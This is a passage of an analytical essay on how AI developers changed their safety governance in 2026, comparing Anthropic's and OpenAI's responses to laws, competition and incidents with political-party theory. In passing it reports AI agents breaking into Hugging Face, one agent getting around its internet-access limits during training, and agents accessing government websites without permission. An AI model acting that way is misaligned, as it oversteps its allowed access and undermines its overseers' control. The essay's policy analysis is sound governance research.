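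This argument depends on how rivals would respond. They might ignore a pause, but Williams and Freund point out that a company that stopped and explained why could also persuade governments to act. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed its policy in anticipation of a competitive problem, much as companies do before a law applies.

Williams and Freund report a further reason for the rewrite. Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required subjective judgements. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in writing how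 it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so it was not simply trying to avoid writing one.

Williams and Freund were at first critical of the new policy and then became more favourable. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old one, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still had several objections:

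- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits the danger will attract less attention than a broken promise.
- Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.
- A company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.
- Anthropic could have promised more on its own at little cost, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.
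- Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

The last objection is now somewhat weaker. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, although the policy required such reviews only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic revised the policy four times by July without restoring the old commitment. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's role in outside reviews, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective on 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also requires Anthropic to give the full text to at least 200 staff, where previously everyone with regular clearance had to receive it.

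Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated research. Version 3.0 of its policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant faster progress overall or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified overall progress. Version 3.4 added that a model would not cross the threshold if it greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. These revisions support the argument that legislators should not write exact thresholds into statutes, but they also show that Anthropic can change the threshold as its models approach it.

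### Whether the compliance framework made the change easier

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment 54 days after SB 53 took effect and 67 days after publishing its separate compliance framework. This timing suggests the hypothesis that Anthropic could rewrite the RSP more freely once a different document met its legal duties. Williams and Freund mention the compliance framework only in a footnote and don't make this causal claim.

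The hypothesis is a weak explanation for the change to the pause, because SB 53 would have allowed that change as long as Anthropic published its reasons, which it did. Google DeepMind and xAI had also weakened commitments in 2025 without first publishing separate compliance documents, although SB 53 did not yet apply to them.

The separate compliance framework is a more plausible explanation for changes to the RSP's list of risks. Version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear threats and removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. The compliance framework still covers all these threats. If the RSP had also served as that framework, Anthropic would probably have had to justify the removals publicly and might have left a gap in its legal compliance. The RSP now uses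 Anthropic's own understanding of catastrophic risk and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents. Having two documents therefore probably made it easier to narrow the RSP, but showing that Anthropic separated them for that reason would require drafting records.

Regulation may also have influenced what replaced the commitment. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain much the same information as the summaries SB 53 requires and the model reports under the EU's Code. Anthropic already had to collect some of this material, so publishing more of it took less work.

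The Code also keeps in place a commitment similar to the old one. Signatories, including Anthropic, agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic decides what is acceptable, so this may constrain the company only loosely, but it still has a conditional duty to stop.

### Pressure from the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon in the same month that it released version 3.0. As a result, it was designated a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

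The dispute and version 3.0 concerned different matters, which Anthropic manages through different policies. The pause commitment was about when Anthropic would develop or release a model, whereas the dispute was about what a customer could do with it. Anthropic's published reasons for version 3.0 concern competition and the design of the RSP. A general retreat under political pressure would not explain why Anthropic gave up the pause commitment but kept its limits on military use.

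The dispute shows that governments can influence a developer's limits as customers as well as legislators. A law such as SB 53 is public, takes effect on a set date and applies to every large developer, whereas a purchasing department can pressure one company in private and punish a refusal quickly. SB 53 gives a developer little protection against such pressure, because it concerns catastrophic risk and leaves most decisions about acceptable customers to the company. In the theory of party change, losing favour with the Pentagon resembles losing a place in government. Anthropic's refusal suggests that keeping official favour was not its primary goal, at least when it conflicted with these two limits.

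### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

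OpenAI had committed to this kind of precaution almost 16 months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development, not only before release, if a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI acted while still unsure whether Astra had reached that level. The voluntary policy therefore appears to have affected the company's conduct at some commercial cost, which is evidence that such policies are more than publicity. However, the recent break-in may have made OpenAI more willing to follow this one.

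OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the break-in and the Astra tests. It described more secure research environments, wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and more alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. These are mainly changes in conduct, which a company can make without changing who has the final say on a release.

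The slowdown in Astra's release was brief, and OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival companies. The article links the discussion to the security failures and to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

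More incidents led to another pause later in September, this time in the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In one case, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. In others, agents accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. At the end of November, it was unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

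### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November, nine months after arguing that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe. It postponed early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It also set a 14-day waiting period before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the extra six weeks would give the company time for technical and staffing changes.

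Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had already moved "dozens" of employees to safety, safeguards and alignment, and that more than 100 others would follow. The total may be around 150, most of whom had not yet moved when he announced it. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic will extend the delay in January if it is dissatisfied with its progress.

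Amodei said the delay was not a response to any known or suspected incident. That distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses, but the summer's events could still have influenced it. Anthropic had reported unauthorised behaviour by its own models, and Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. He may have meant that no particular failure forced the delay.

The delay is consistent with the new RSP, which leaves Anthropic free to pause, but it weakens the claim that competition makes pausing impractical. Anthropic acted alone, 11 days after its stock market debut, when one might expect new shareholders to press for faster releases. However, the company had released updated models during the autumn, and the delay lasted only six weeks, while the argument behind version 3.0 concerned pauses long enough for rivals to take the lead.

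Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also make companies more careful, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this usually has good effects, but suspects that some candidates praise safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company that leads the race to set an example speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Neither provides data showing which effect is larger.

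### Evaluators inside the company

The clearest change to governance after the incidents was that Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei proposed this in September, and on 15 October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

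METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with removing it. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use confidentiality to hide an unfavourable conclusion.

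Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and says Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

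The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for such access because it happened during development. Outside evaluators had often tested models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the problem, and that evaluators also need to see a company's monitoring and internal use of its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

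Six people may be too few to assess AI risks at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work inside large banks, but Krell notes that bank inspectors have bigger teams and decades of established procedure. Anthropic also volunteered for the arrangement and no law requires it to continue, whereas a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

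At least four months before the break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The incidents probably sped up a move to longer and closer outside access that was already under way.

### How the shocks compare with the laws

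The table compares SB 53 with the other pressures.

| Pressure | Response | Time taken | What changed first | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI published compliance frameworks | 81 to 241 days after the governor signed | Policy | Continuing; material changes need published reasons |
| Competition | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | No clear starting date | Policy | Still absent from the July 2026 version |
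| Pentagon demands | Anthropic refused | Within February 2026 | Neither policy nor structure | No change to last |
| Possible Critical abilities in Astra | OpenAI restricted work on the model | Announced with the finding | Conduct, under an existing policy | Model launched about a month later |
| OpenAI's agent incidents | OpenAI paused training and tightened security | Days to weeks | Conduct | August slowdown was brief; end of September pause unclear |
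| Incidents and calls for a slower pace | Anthropic brought in METR | About a month after the promise | Structure | Continuing, but voluntary |
| No single event | Anthropic delayed training and moved staff | No clear starting date | Conduct and staffing | Until January 2027, when Anthropic will review it |

Companies responded faster to incidents than to SB 53. One reason is that SB 53 set a date to prepare for, so companies had little to gain from finishing months early, whereas each day of delay after a break-in could allow another break-in. Announcing a pause also takes less time than writing a legal document.

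The changes also came in a different order. The clearest response to SB 53 was a published document, while incidents changed conduct or structure first. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so the written policy is likely to come last. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a partial exception because the policy already existed, but OpenAI did not need to write a new document before acting.

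Changes required by law probably last longer than voluntary ones. A large developer cannot withdraw its SB 53 framework when public attention fades, but it can end a voluntary pause or remove embedded evaluators. Some voluntary changes have lasted, though. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a goal on testing its safeguards, almost three months early, so the roadmap was still in use eight months after version 3.0 introduced it. It is too early to tell whether the use of embedded evaluators will last.

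### When several causes fall close together

The events of 2026 were so close together that a change often cannot be assigned to one cause. The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law on 6 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra on 7 August. It had signed the Code, so European officials could have asked why it was continuing to develop a model whose risks it might not be able to control.

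The Astra finding seems to explain OpenAI's response better than the start of European enforcement, which affected many models at once. OpenAI cited a test result and a threshold from its own policy, and it restricted the model that had produced the result. But enforcement could still have made OpenAI act sooner or more thoroughly, and its public statements would not necessarily mention that.

Timing can also be evidence against a cause. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its internal policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to make informal inquiries. Version 3.0 of the RSP is a more likely cause of the revision than SB 53, though lawyers may have considered both. SB 53's rules on anonymous reporting had taken effect on 1 January, and a company that needed the revision to comply would have made it by then. Anthropic also said that the revision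 brought the policy into line with version 3.0.

Responses to rivals are harder to identify. On 30 November, hours after Amodei published an essay, OpenAI published its own, proposing shared safety standards that would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI probably could not have written the whole essay in that time, so Anthropic may have influenced the date more than the content. Other possible influences were ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, which fell on the same day, and the lawsuit California had filed against OpenAI two weeks earlier.

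To measure an event's effect, researchers would normally compare the affected company with a similar one that did not experience it. But the few leading AI developers are subject to many of the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers and watch one another closely. If Google tightened its security in response to the break-in at OpenAI, comparing the two companies would underestimate the incident's effect, because Google's behavior would also reflect the incident.

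Incidents can also lead to laws. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in, and the White House accord followed in September. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. If legislators adopt some of these ideas, companies may already be following them, and the law would then appear to have caused practices it only codified.

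The next overlap is due in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on the first of the month and Anthropic decides whether to extend its training delay. Anthropic also plans to release a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Because Anthropic announced both plans in advance, observers can compare its actions with those plans and consider the new laws as a possible cause only where the two differ.

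## Where party models fail to describe firms

Harmel and Janda wrote about parties, which have members, stand for election and sometimes govern. An AI developer has employees, customers and owners instead, and it never governs. Strom developed his theory for parties in parliamentary democracies, and warned that political scientists had not clearly specified when a party would put votes, office or policy first. Such theories are even less certain when applied to companies. Six differences between parties and developers matter most, and each weakens at least one prediction.

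### Elections and markets

Parties competing in an election all get their results on the same known date and in the same units, so their leaders cannot easily deny a defeat. Tests of party change rely on this. Harmel and colleagues looked for changes soon after bad elections, and van Nijnanten (2019), in *Parties under pressure*, studied the choices parties made after heavy defeats.

An AI developer's customers can leave at any time, and its investors usually have votes in proportion to their shares. Defeat is also harder for a developer to recognise than for a party. Vote shares add up to 100%, so one party's gain is another's loss, but a developer in a growing market can lose market share while its revenue rises. Its managers could mistake a defeat like the West German Social Democrats' in 1957 for a good year.

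The theory's prediction that broad changes cluster after a bad election result therefore does not apply to firms. Quarterly financial reports are a poor substitute for elections because they come so often that almost any policy change would follow one within three months, whether or not the results had caused it.

Bad publicity is a closer counterpart to an election defeat. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Responsible AI here mainly meant fairness and avoiding bias. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and 13 mentioned customers. Six said a list of other companies' public failures helped. In party theory the shock happens to the party itself, but a rival's embarrassment could be enough to prompt change at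 these companies. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and interviewed people in 2023, before any of the frontier safety laws applied.

### Employees without votes

Party members often have formal rights, such as choosing the leader. In June 2016 most British Labour MPs voted no confidence in Jeremy Corbyn, the party leader, but the vote had no formal effect, and the party's members and supporters re-elected him that September. Employees of an AI developer have no vote on who leads the company, but they can protest, resign or threaten to resign.

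A protest at OpenAI in 2026 shows that this can work. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and had pledged another $25 million. According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make the second payment and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and attributes the decision to pressure from staff. According to a summary of those messages in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees had warned that his support for the group was harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to Anthropic.

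Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that such employees have power because their talent is hard to replace. Strom's party leaders gave volunteers some control over decisions for a similar reason. But Brockman changed only one decision about his own money, and the reports mention no new rights for staff.

This weakens the prediction that pressure from staff changes a company's structure before its policy. Employees can win one argument and still have no say in the next. Their influence also depends on how hard the job market makes it to replace them, so a few senior researchers may have more influence than hundreds of other staff.

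### Owners and suppliers

Parties depend on donors, trade unions or the state for money, but nobody owns them. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and can overrule its managers. Developers without a parent company still need enormous amounts of computing power, which few suppliers can provide. Some of these suppliers also invest in the developers and compete with them, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done with Anthropic.

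The closest counterpart in party politics to a supplier of computing power may be the trade unions that helped found the British Labour Party and for decades cast most of the votes at its conference. But the unions used that power through the party's own rules. A supplier could stop a developer's training run by withholding computing power, even if the developer's board had approved the run.

Harmel and Janda's model requires the dominant faction to agree to a change. This condition fails for a company whose owner or supplier can impose or block one. It can also be unclear whose primary goal matters. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers might put safety first while Alphabet puts revenue first. An observer who studied only DeepMind could then predict the wrong response to a law.

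### Promises that carry penalties

Courts rarely enforce party manifestos. In 2008 the British businessman Stuart Wheeler argued that the government had to hold a referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty because it had promised one on an earlier treaty. The High Court rejected his claim and treated the question as one for Parliament. Voters can punish a broken promise, but they usually have to wait for an election and weigh the promise against everything else the party offers.

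Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty at any time if a large developer breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The law exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake carries less legal risk than a confident claim that nobody has checked.

A party that wants votes has reason to promise a lot, because voters may reward the promise and no court will enforce it. A developer has reason to promise little in any document that the state can enforce. The theory's comparison between manifestos and safety policies therefore fits voluntary policies better than compliance frameworks. Even for voluntary policies the fit is imperfect, because California's rules on misleading statements also cover what a company says outside its compliance framework.

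Fear of criticism can make a company say less about its responsible AI work, even without a law. One practitioner told Wang and colleagues that their employer did such work but avoided mentioning it in case it drew criticism. A political party, by contrast, has little reason to hide work that voters would like.

### Who writes the rules

Pizzimenti, Masi and Luperi Baglini (2024), in *Party Organizational Development*, point out that parties in office can write the laws on party competition, including election, campaign finance and media laws. A governing party that expected a new voting system to hurt it could try to block the change in parliament, whereas an AI developer would have to persuade lawmakers to block a law it opposed.

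AI companies and their backers have spent heavily on persuasion. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

It is unclear how much the spending achieved. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, the rival network that Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Both accounts can be true, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway.

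Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his June primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

A party in office can sometimes remove a legal threat before having to respond to it. A developer has less control over the law, so it probably changes more often in anticipation of one, as Anthropic and xAI did before SB 53 took effect. Janda's theory does not explain anticipatory change, which regulation commonly produces in firms. A minor party with no seats is more like a developer in this respect, because it must also follow rules that others wrote.

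### Several governments at once

A national party mainly answers to one electorate under one set of election laws. The EU may also put pressure on the party, but the party still competes for votes at home. A developer may have to satisfy the EU, three American states and the federal government at the same time, and their demands may differ.

An AI developer can also respond differently in each jurisdiction. Meta kept some models out of the EU, whereas a national party cannot leave its own country to avoid a law it dislikes. Developers can also campaign over which government should regulate them. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future has advertised for a single national standard in place of separate state rules. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which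 opposes federal laws that would override state rules.

Harmel and Janda predict that a shock to one of a party's lesser goals should cause a small change. This prediction can fail for AI developers. If one document is easier to maintain than several, a law in a modest market could change a developer's policy everywhere. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, covers manipulation, which only the European rules require. A company may also respond less than a party would, by treating a demand that would be a serious shock to a national party as a local problem and assigning it to a subsidiary.

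### Leaders and factions at OpenAI in 2023

The parts of the theory about leaders, factions and shocks fit firms better than the parts about votes and office. The Hugging Face break-in counts as a shock under the theory because it led OpenAI to reconsider how it trained its models. OpenAI's board crisis provides the best evidence on leaders and factions.

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. OpenAI announced an agreement for his return late on 21 November.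 Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Party theory explains some of this well. The directors had the legal power to replace the leader, but they did not control the people and computing power the company needed, so they could not make the change last. The theory also predicts that a faction that wins a bitter internal fight should be able to pursue the changes it wants. OpenAI's proposal a year later to end the nonprofit's control of its business fits that prediction, but the company also needed to raise a great deal of money and might have made the same proposal without the crisis.

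The crisis also shows the limits of the comparison. Microsoft had no seat on the board, yet its job offer made the employees' threat believable. The letter is not clear evidence of what employees thought about safety, because many owned shares and the crisis had put a planned share sale at risk. Some probably signed out of loyalty or because their colleagues had.

OpenAI had also lost a faction before, when seven employees, including Dario Amodei, left over the company's approach to AI development and founded Anthropic in 2021. A dissatisfied group in a political party may likewise leave and form a new party. In both cases, the split can make the original organisation more united but also give it a competitor.

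### Staff and executives as political donors

In 1973, the political scientist John May proposed that a party's activists hold more extreme views than its leaders or its voters. Leaders moderate their views because they want to win elections, while activists volunteer because they care about policy. If the same were true of AI developers, staff would hold stronger views on regulation than executives, who have to consider customers and investors.

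The evidence for May's law is weak even for parties. *The law of curvilinear disparities revisited* (Belchior and Freire, 2017) describes it as often tested and "mainly refuted". *The Death of May's Law* (Wager, Bale and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of British members of parliament, party members and voters. It found larger gaps between politicians and voters than between politicians and party members, and concluded that the law did not hold. *Congressional Leadership 1965-96* (Grofman, Koetzle and McGann, 2002) found that party leaders in the US House of Representatives tended to be further from the centre than their party's median member. *Pragmatists, Ideologues and the General Law of Curvilinear Disparity* (Kennedy, Lyons and Fitzgerald, 2006) did find limited support for the law in the Irish Labour Party.

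Springer's *Fixing May's Law?* defends the law, arguing that researchers should test it using parties' official positions rather than their leaders' opinions. The need to win votes gives leaders a reason to moderate what the party proposes, but it need not change what they privately believe. When Springer tested German parties this way, May's pattern became one of the most common. This suggests comparing the views of a developer's staff with both the company's official position and its executives' own donations.

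Mission Local examined federal donation records from January 2025 to June 2026. The table lists the main donations it found that relate to AI regulation. Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance are political groups that supported Bores.

| Company | Gifts from staff | Gifts from executives | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 million from five people to Public First; $790,000 from one to Dream NYC; $254,000 from 45 to Bores; about $200,000 from 34 to Wiener | $1 million from Dario Amodei to Public First | The same |
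| OpenAI | $205,000 from two people to Guardrails Alliance; $200,000 from one to Dream NYC; $86,000 from 16 to Bores; $93,000 from 17 to Wiener | $25 million from Brockman and his wife to Leading the Future; $7,000 from Altman to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced an AI security bill | Staff and president opposed |
| Google DeepMind | $250,000 from one person to Public First; about $19,000 from four to Wiener | None reported | Unknown |

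Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fits May's law in its original form. At Anthropic, staff and the chief executive gave to the same cause, and the company gave far more than either. At OpenAI, Brockman funded the side opposing his staff's, rather than taking a more moderate version of their position. The staff gifts in the table total $584,000, about 2% of what he and his wife gave Leading the Future.

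Springer's version fits OpenAI better. The company's support for the Illinois audit law is much closer to its staff donors' position than Brockman's donations were. It may still be milder than their position, as Springer would expect. However, the comparison lacks OpenAI's customers, whose views nobody has measured. The public is a poor substitute for them, but it does not seem more relaxed about AI than the staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 58% of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

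The donations are also weak evidence of what most employees believe. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 direct gifts to campaigns by Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The reported average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI staff made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety. Employees who are happy with their company's politics may not donate at all. The records can also be wrong. Transformer found $17,500 in gifts from someone listed at OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

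### What party theory took from the study of organisations

A defender of the comparison could reply that parties are organisations too, and that part of party theory came from research on organisations in general. The best example is Angelo Panebianco's *Political Parties: Organization and Power* (1982 in Italian, 1988 in English). Pizzimenti's *Un dialogo possibile?* calls it a fundamental exception in a field that rarely uses organisation theory.

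Panebianco called the leaders who control a party's main sources of power its "dominant coalition". Harmel and Janda's "dominant faction" is a similar idea. Panebianco's concept works for a company because it focuses on who controls money, people and information, whatever their titles. In November 2023, an observer using it would have looked beyond OpenAI's board to its senior researchers and Microsoft.

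He also studied institutionalisation, the process by which an organisation becomes settled and its members come to value it for its own sake. Janda's *Comparative Political Parties* summarises his argument that a party becomes strongly institutionalised if it spreads from a centre, arises without an outside sponsor and does not depend on its founder's charisma. By analogy, xAI should be weakly institutionalised because of Elon Musk's importance to it, and Google DeepMind because it has a corporate parent. Institutionalisation makes change harder, so both should reorganise more easily than an independent developer of the same age with a less dominant founder, though nobody appears to have tested this.

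Panebianco's work supports comparing developers with parties on leaders and factions, because coalitions and institutionalisation exist in many organisations. But few organisations seek votes or ministerial office, so his work does little to support the claim that a developer's revenue or its standing with government works like a party's primary goal. It also raises the question of why anyone should apply party theory to companies instead of starting with organisation theory. One reason is that Harmel and Janda specify which shocks should matter to which organisations, so their predictions can be proved wrong.

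### Three theories and four decisions

Institutional theory and the economic model of the firm are the main alternatives to party models. According to institutional theory, organisations in the same field come to resemble one another because they meet the expectations of regulators and professions and copy successful rivals. They can do this without changing their daily work, which the theory calls decoupling. In the simplest economic model, a company chooses whatever it expects to be most profitable. Some critics apply this model to every leading AI developer, because investors and suppliers of computing power expect a return on enormous sums.

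The table applies the three theories to four decisions by developers. The predictions are inferences, since the theories' originators did not write about AI developers.

| Decision | Party model | Institutional theory | Profit-maximising firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI split their safety policies in two | A mission-driven company codifies what it does and keeps its own policy; others write the cheapest text that complies | Companies publish the expected document, in similar words, and may keep it separate from their work | Companies put as few promises as possible in the document that carries fines |
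| Meta refuses to sign the EU's Code | A company that puts revenue first refuses if signing threatens sales | Meta signs, because its main rivals do | Meta refuses if signing costs more than the legal certainty is worth |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | It keeps the commitment unless a shock, a new leader or a new faction changes its view | It keeps the commitment on paper, even if it would not pause | It drops the commitment once a pause looks too expensive |
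| OpenAI moves from opposing a state law to promoting several | The change follows a shock or a shift of power inside the company | OpenAI adopts a position that has become normal | OpenAI supports state laws when they are the cheapest route to one standard |

The profit model explains the short compliance frameworks well. It explains Anthropic's Risk Reports less well, unless customers or recruits value them, because they commit the company to more than the law requires. Institutional theory better explains why OpenAI and xAI used some of the same sentences. Pizzimenti and colleagues found a similar pattern among Italian parties between the early 1990s and 2018, when more intensive regulation seemed to be associated with more similar structures and resources. They studied only Italy, which has an unusual party system.

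Meta's refusal to sign the Code counts against institutional theory, at least in its simplest form, because all of Meta's main American rivals signed some or all of it. The party model predicts Meta's refusal, but it also predicts that Google would refuse, since Google probably puts revenue first too. The profit model can explain the difference because Google had more European business customers to reassure.

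Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is a problem for two of the theories. A company interested only in appearances would have left the promise in place and ignored it, but Anthropic withdrew it publicly and accepted the criticism. Under the party model, the change should have an identifiable cause, yet Anthropic had no new chief executive and said that the competitive situation it feared had not arisen. The profit model fits this decision better than it fits the training delay Anthropic announced nine months later. Its defenders could say that the delay protected the company's reputation and so its future sales, but a model that can fit both giving up a commitment to pause and then pausing needs independent evidence of what the company expected each choice to cost.

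OpenAI's changed position broadly fits all three theories. Congress had not passed a national standard, Anthropic had already endorsed a state law, and opposing regulation had become politically riskier. Brockman's donations better distinguish the theories, because they suggest a kind of internal division that the party model allows for and the simplest profit model does not. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global policy chief was said to have helped conceive the group. If so, the company may have been hedging by pursuing a single standard through both state laws and a friendlier Congress.
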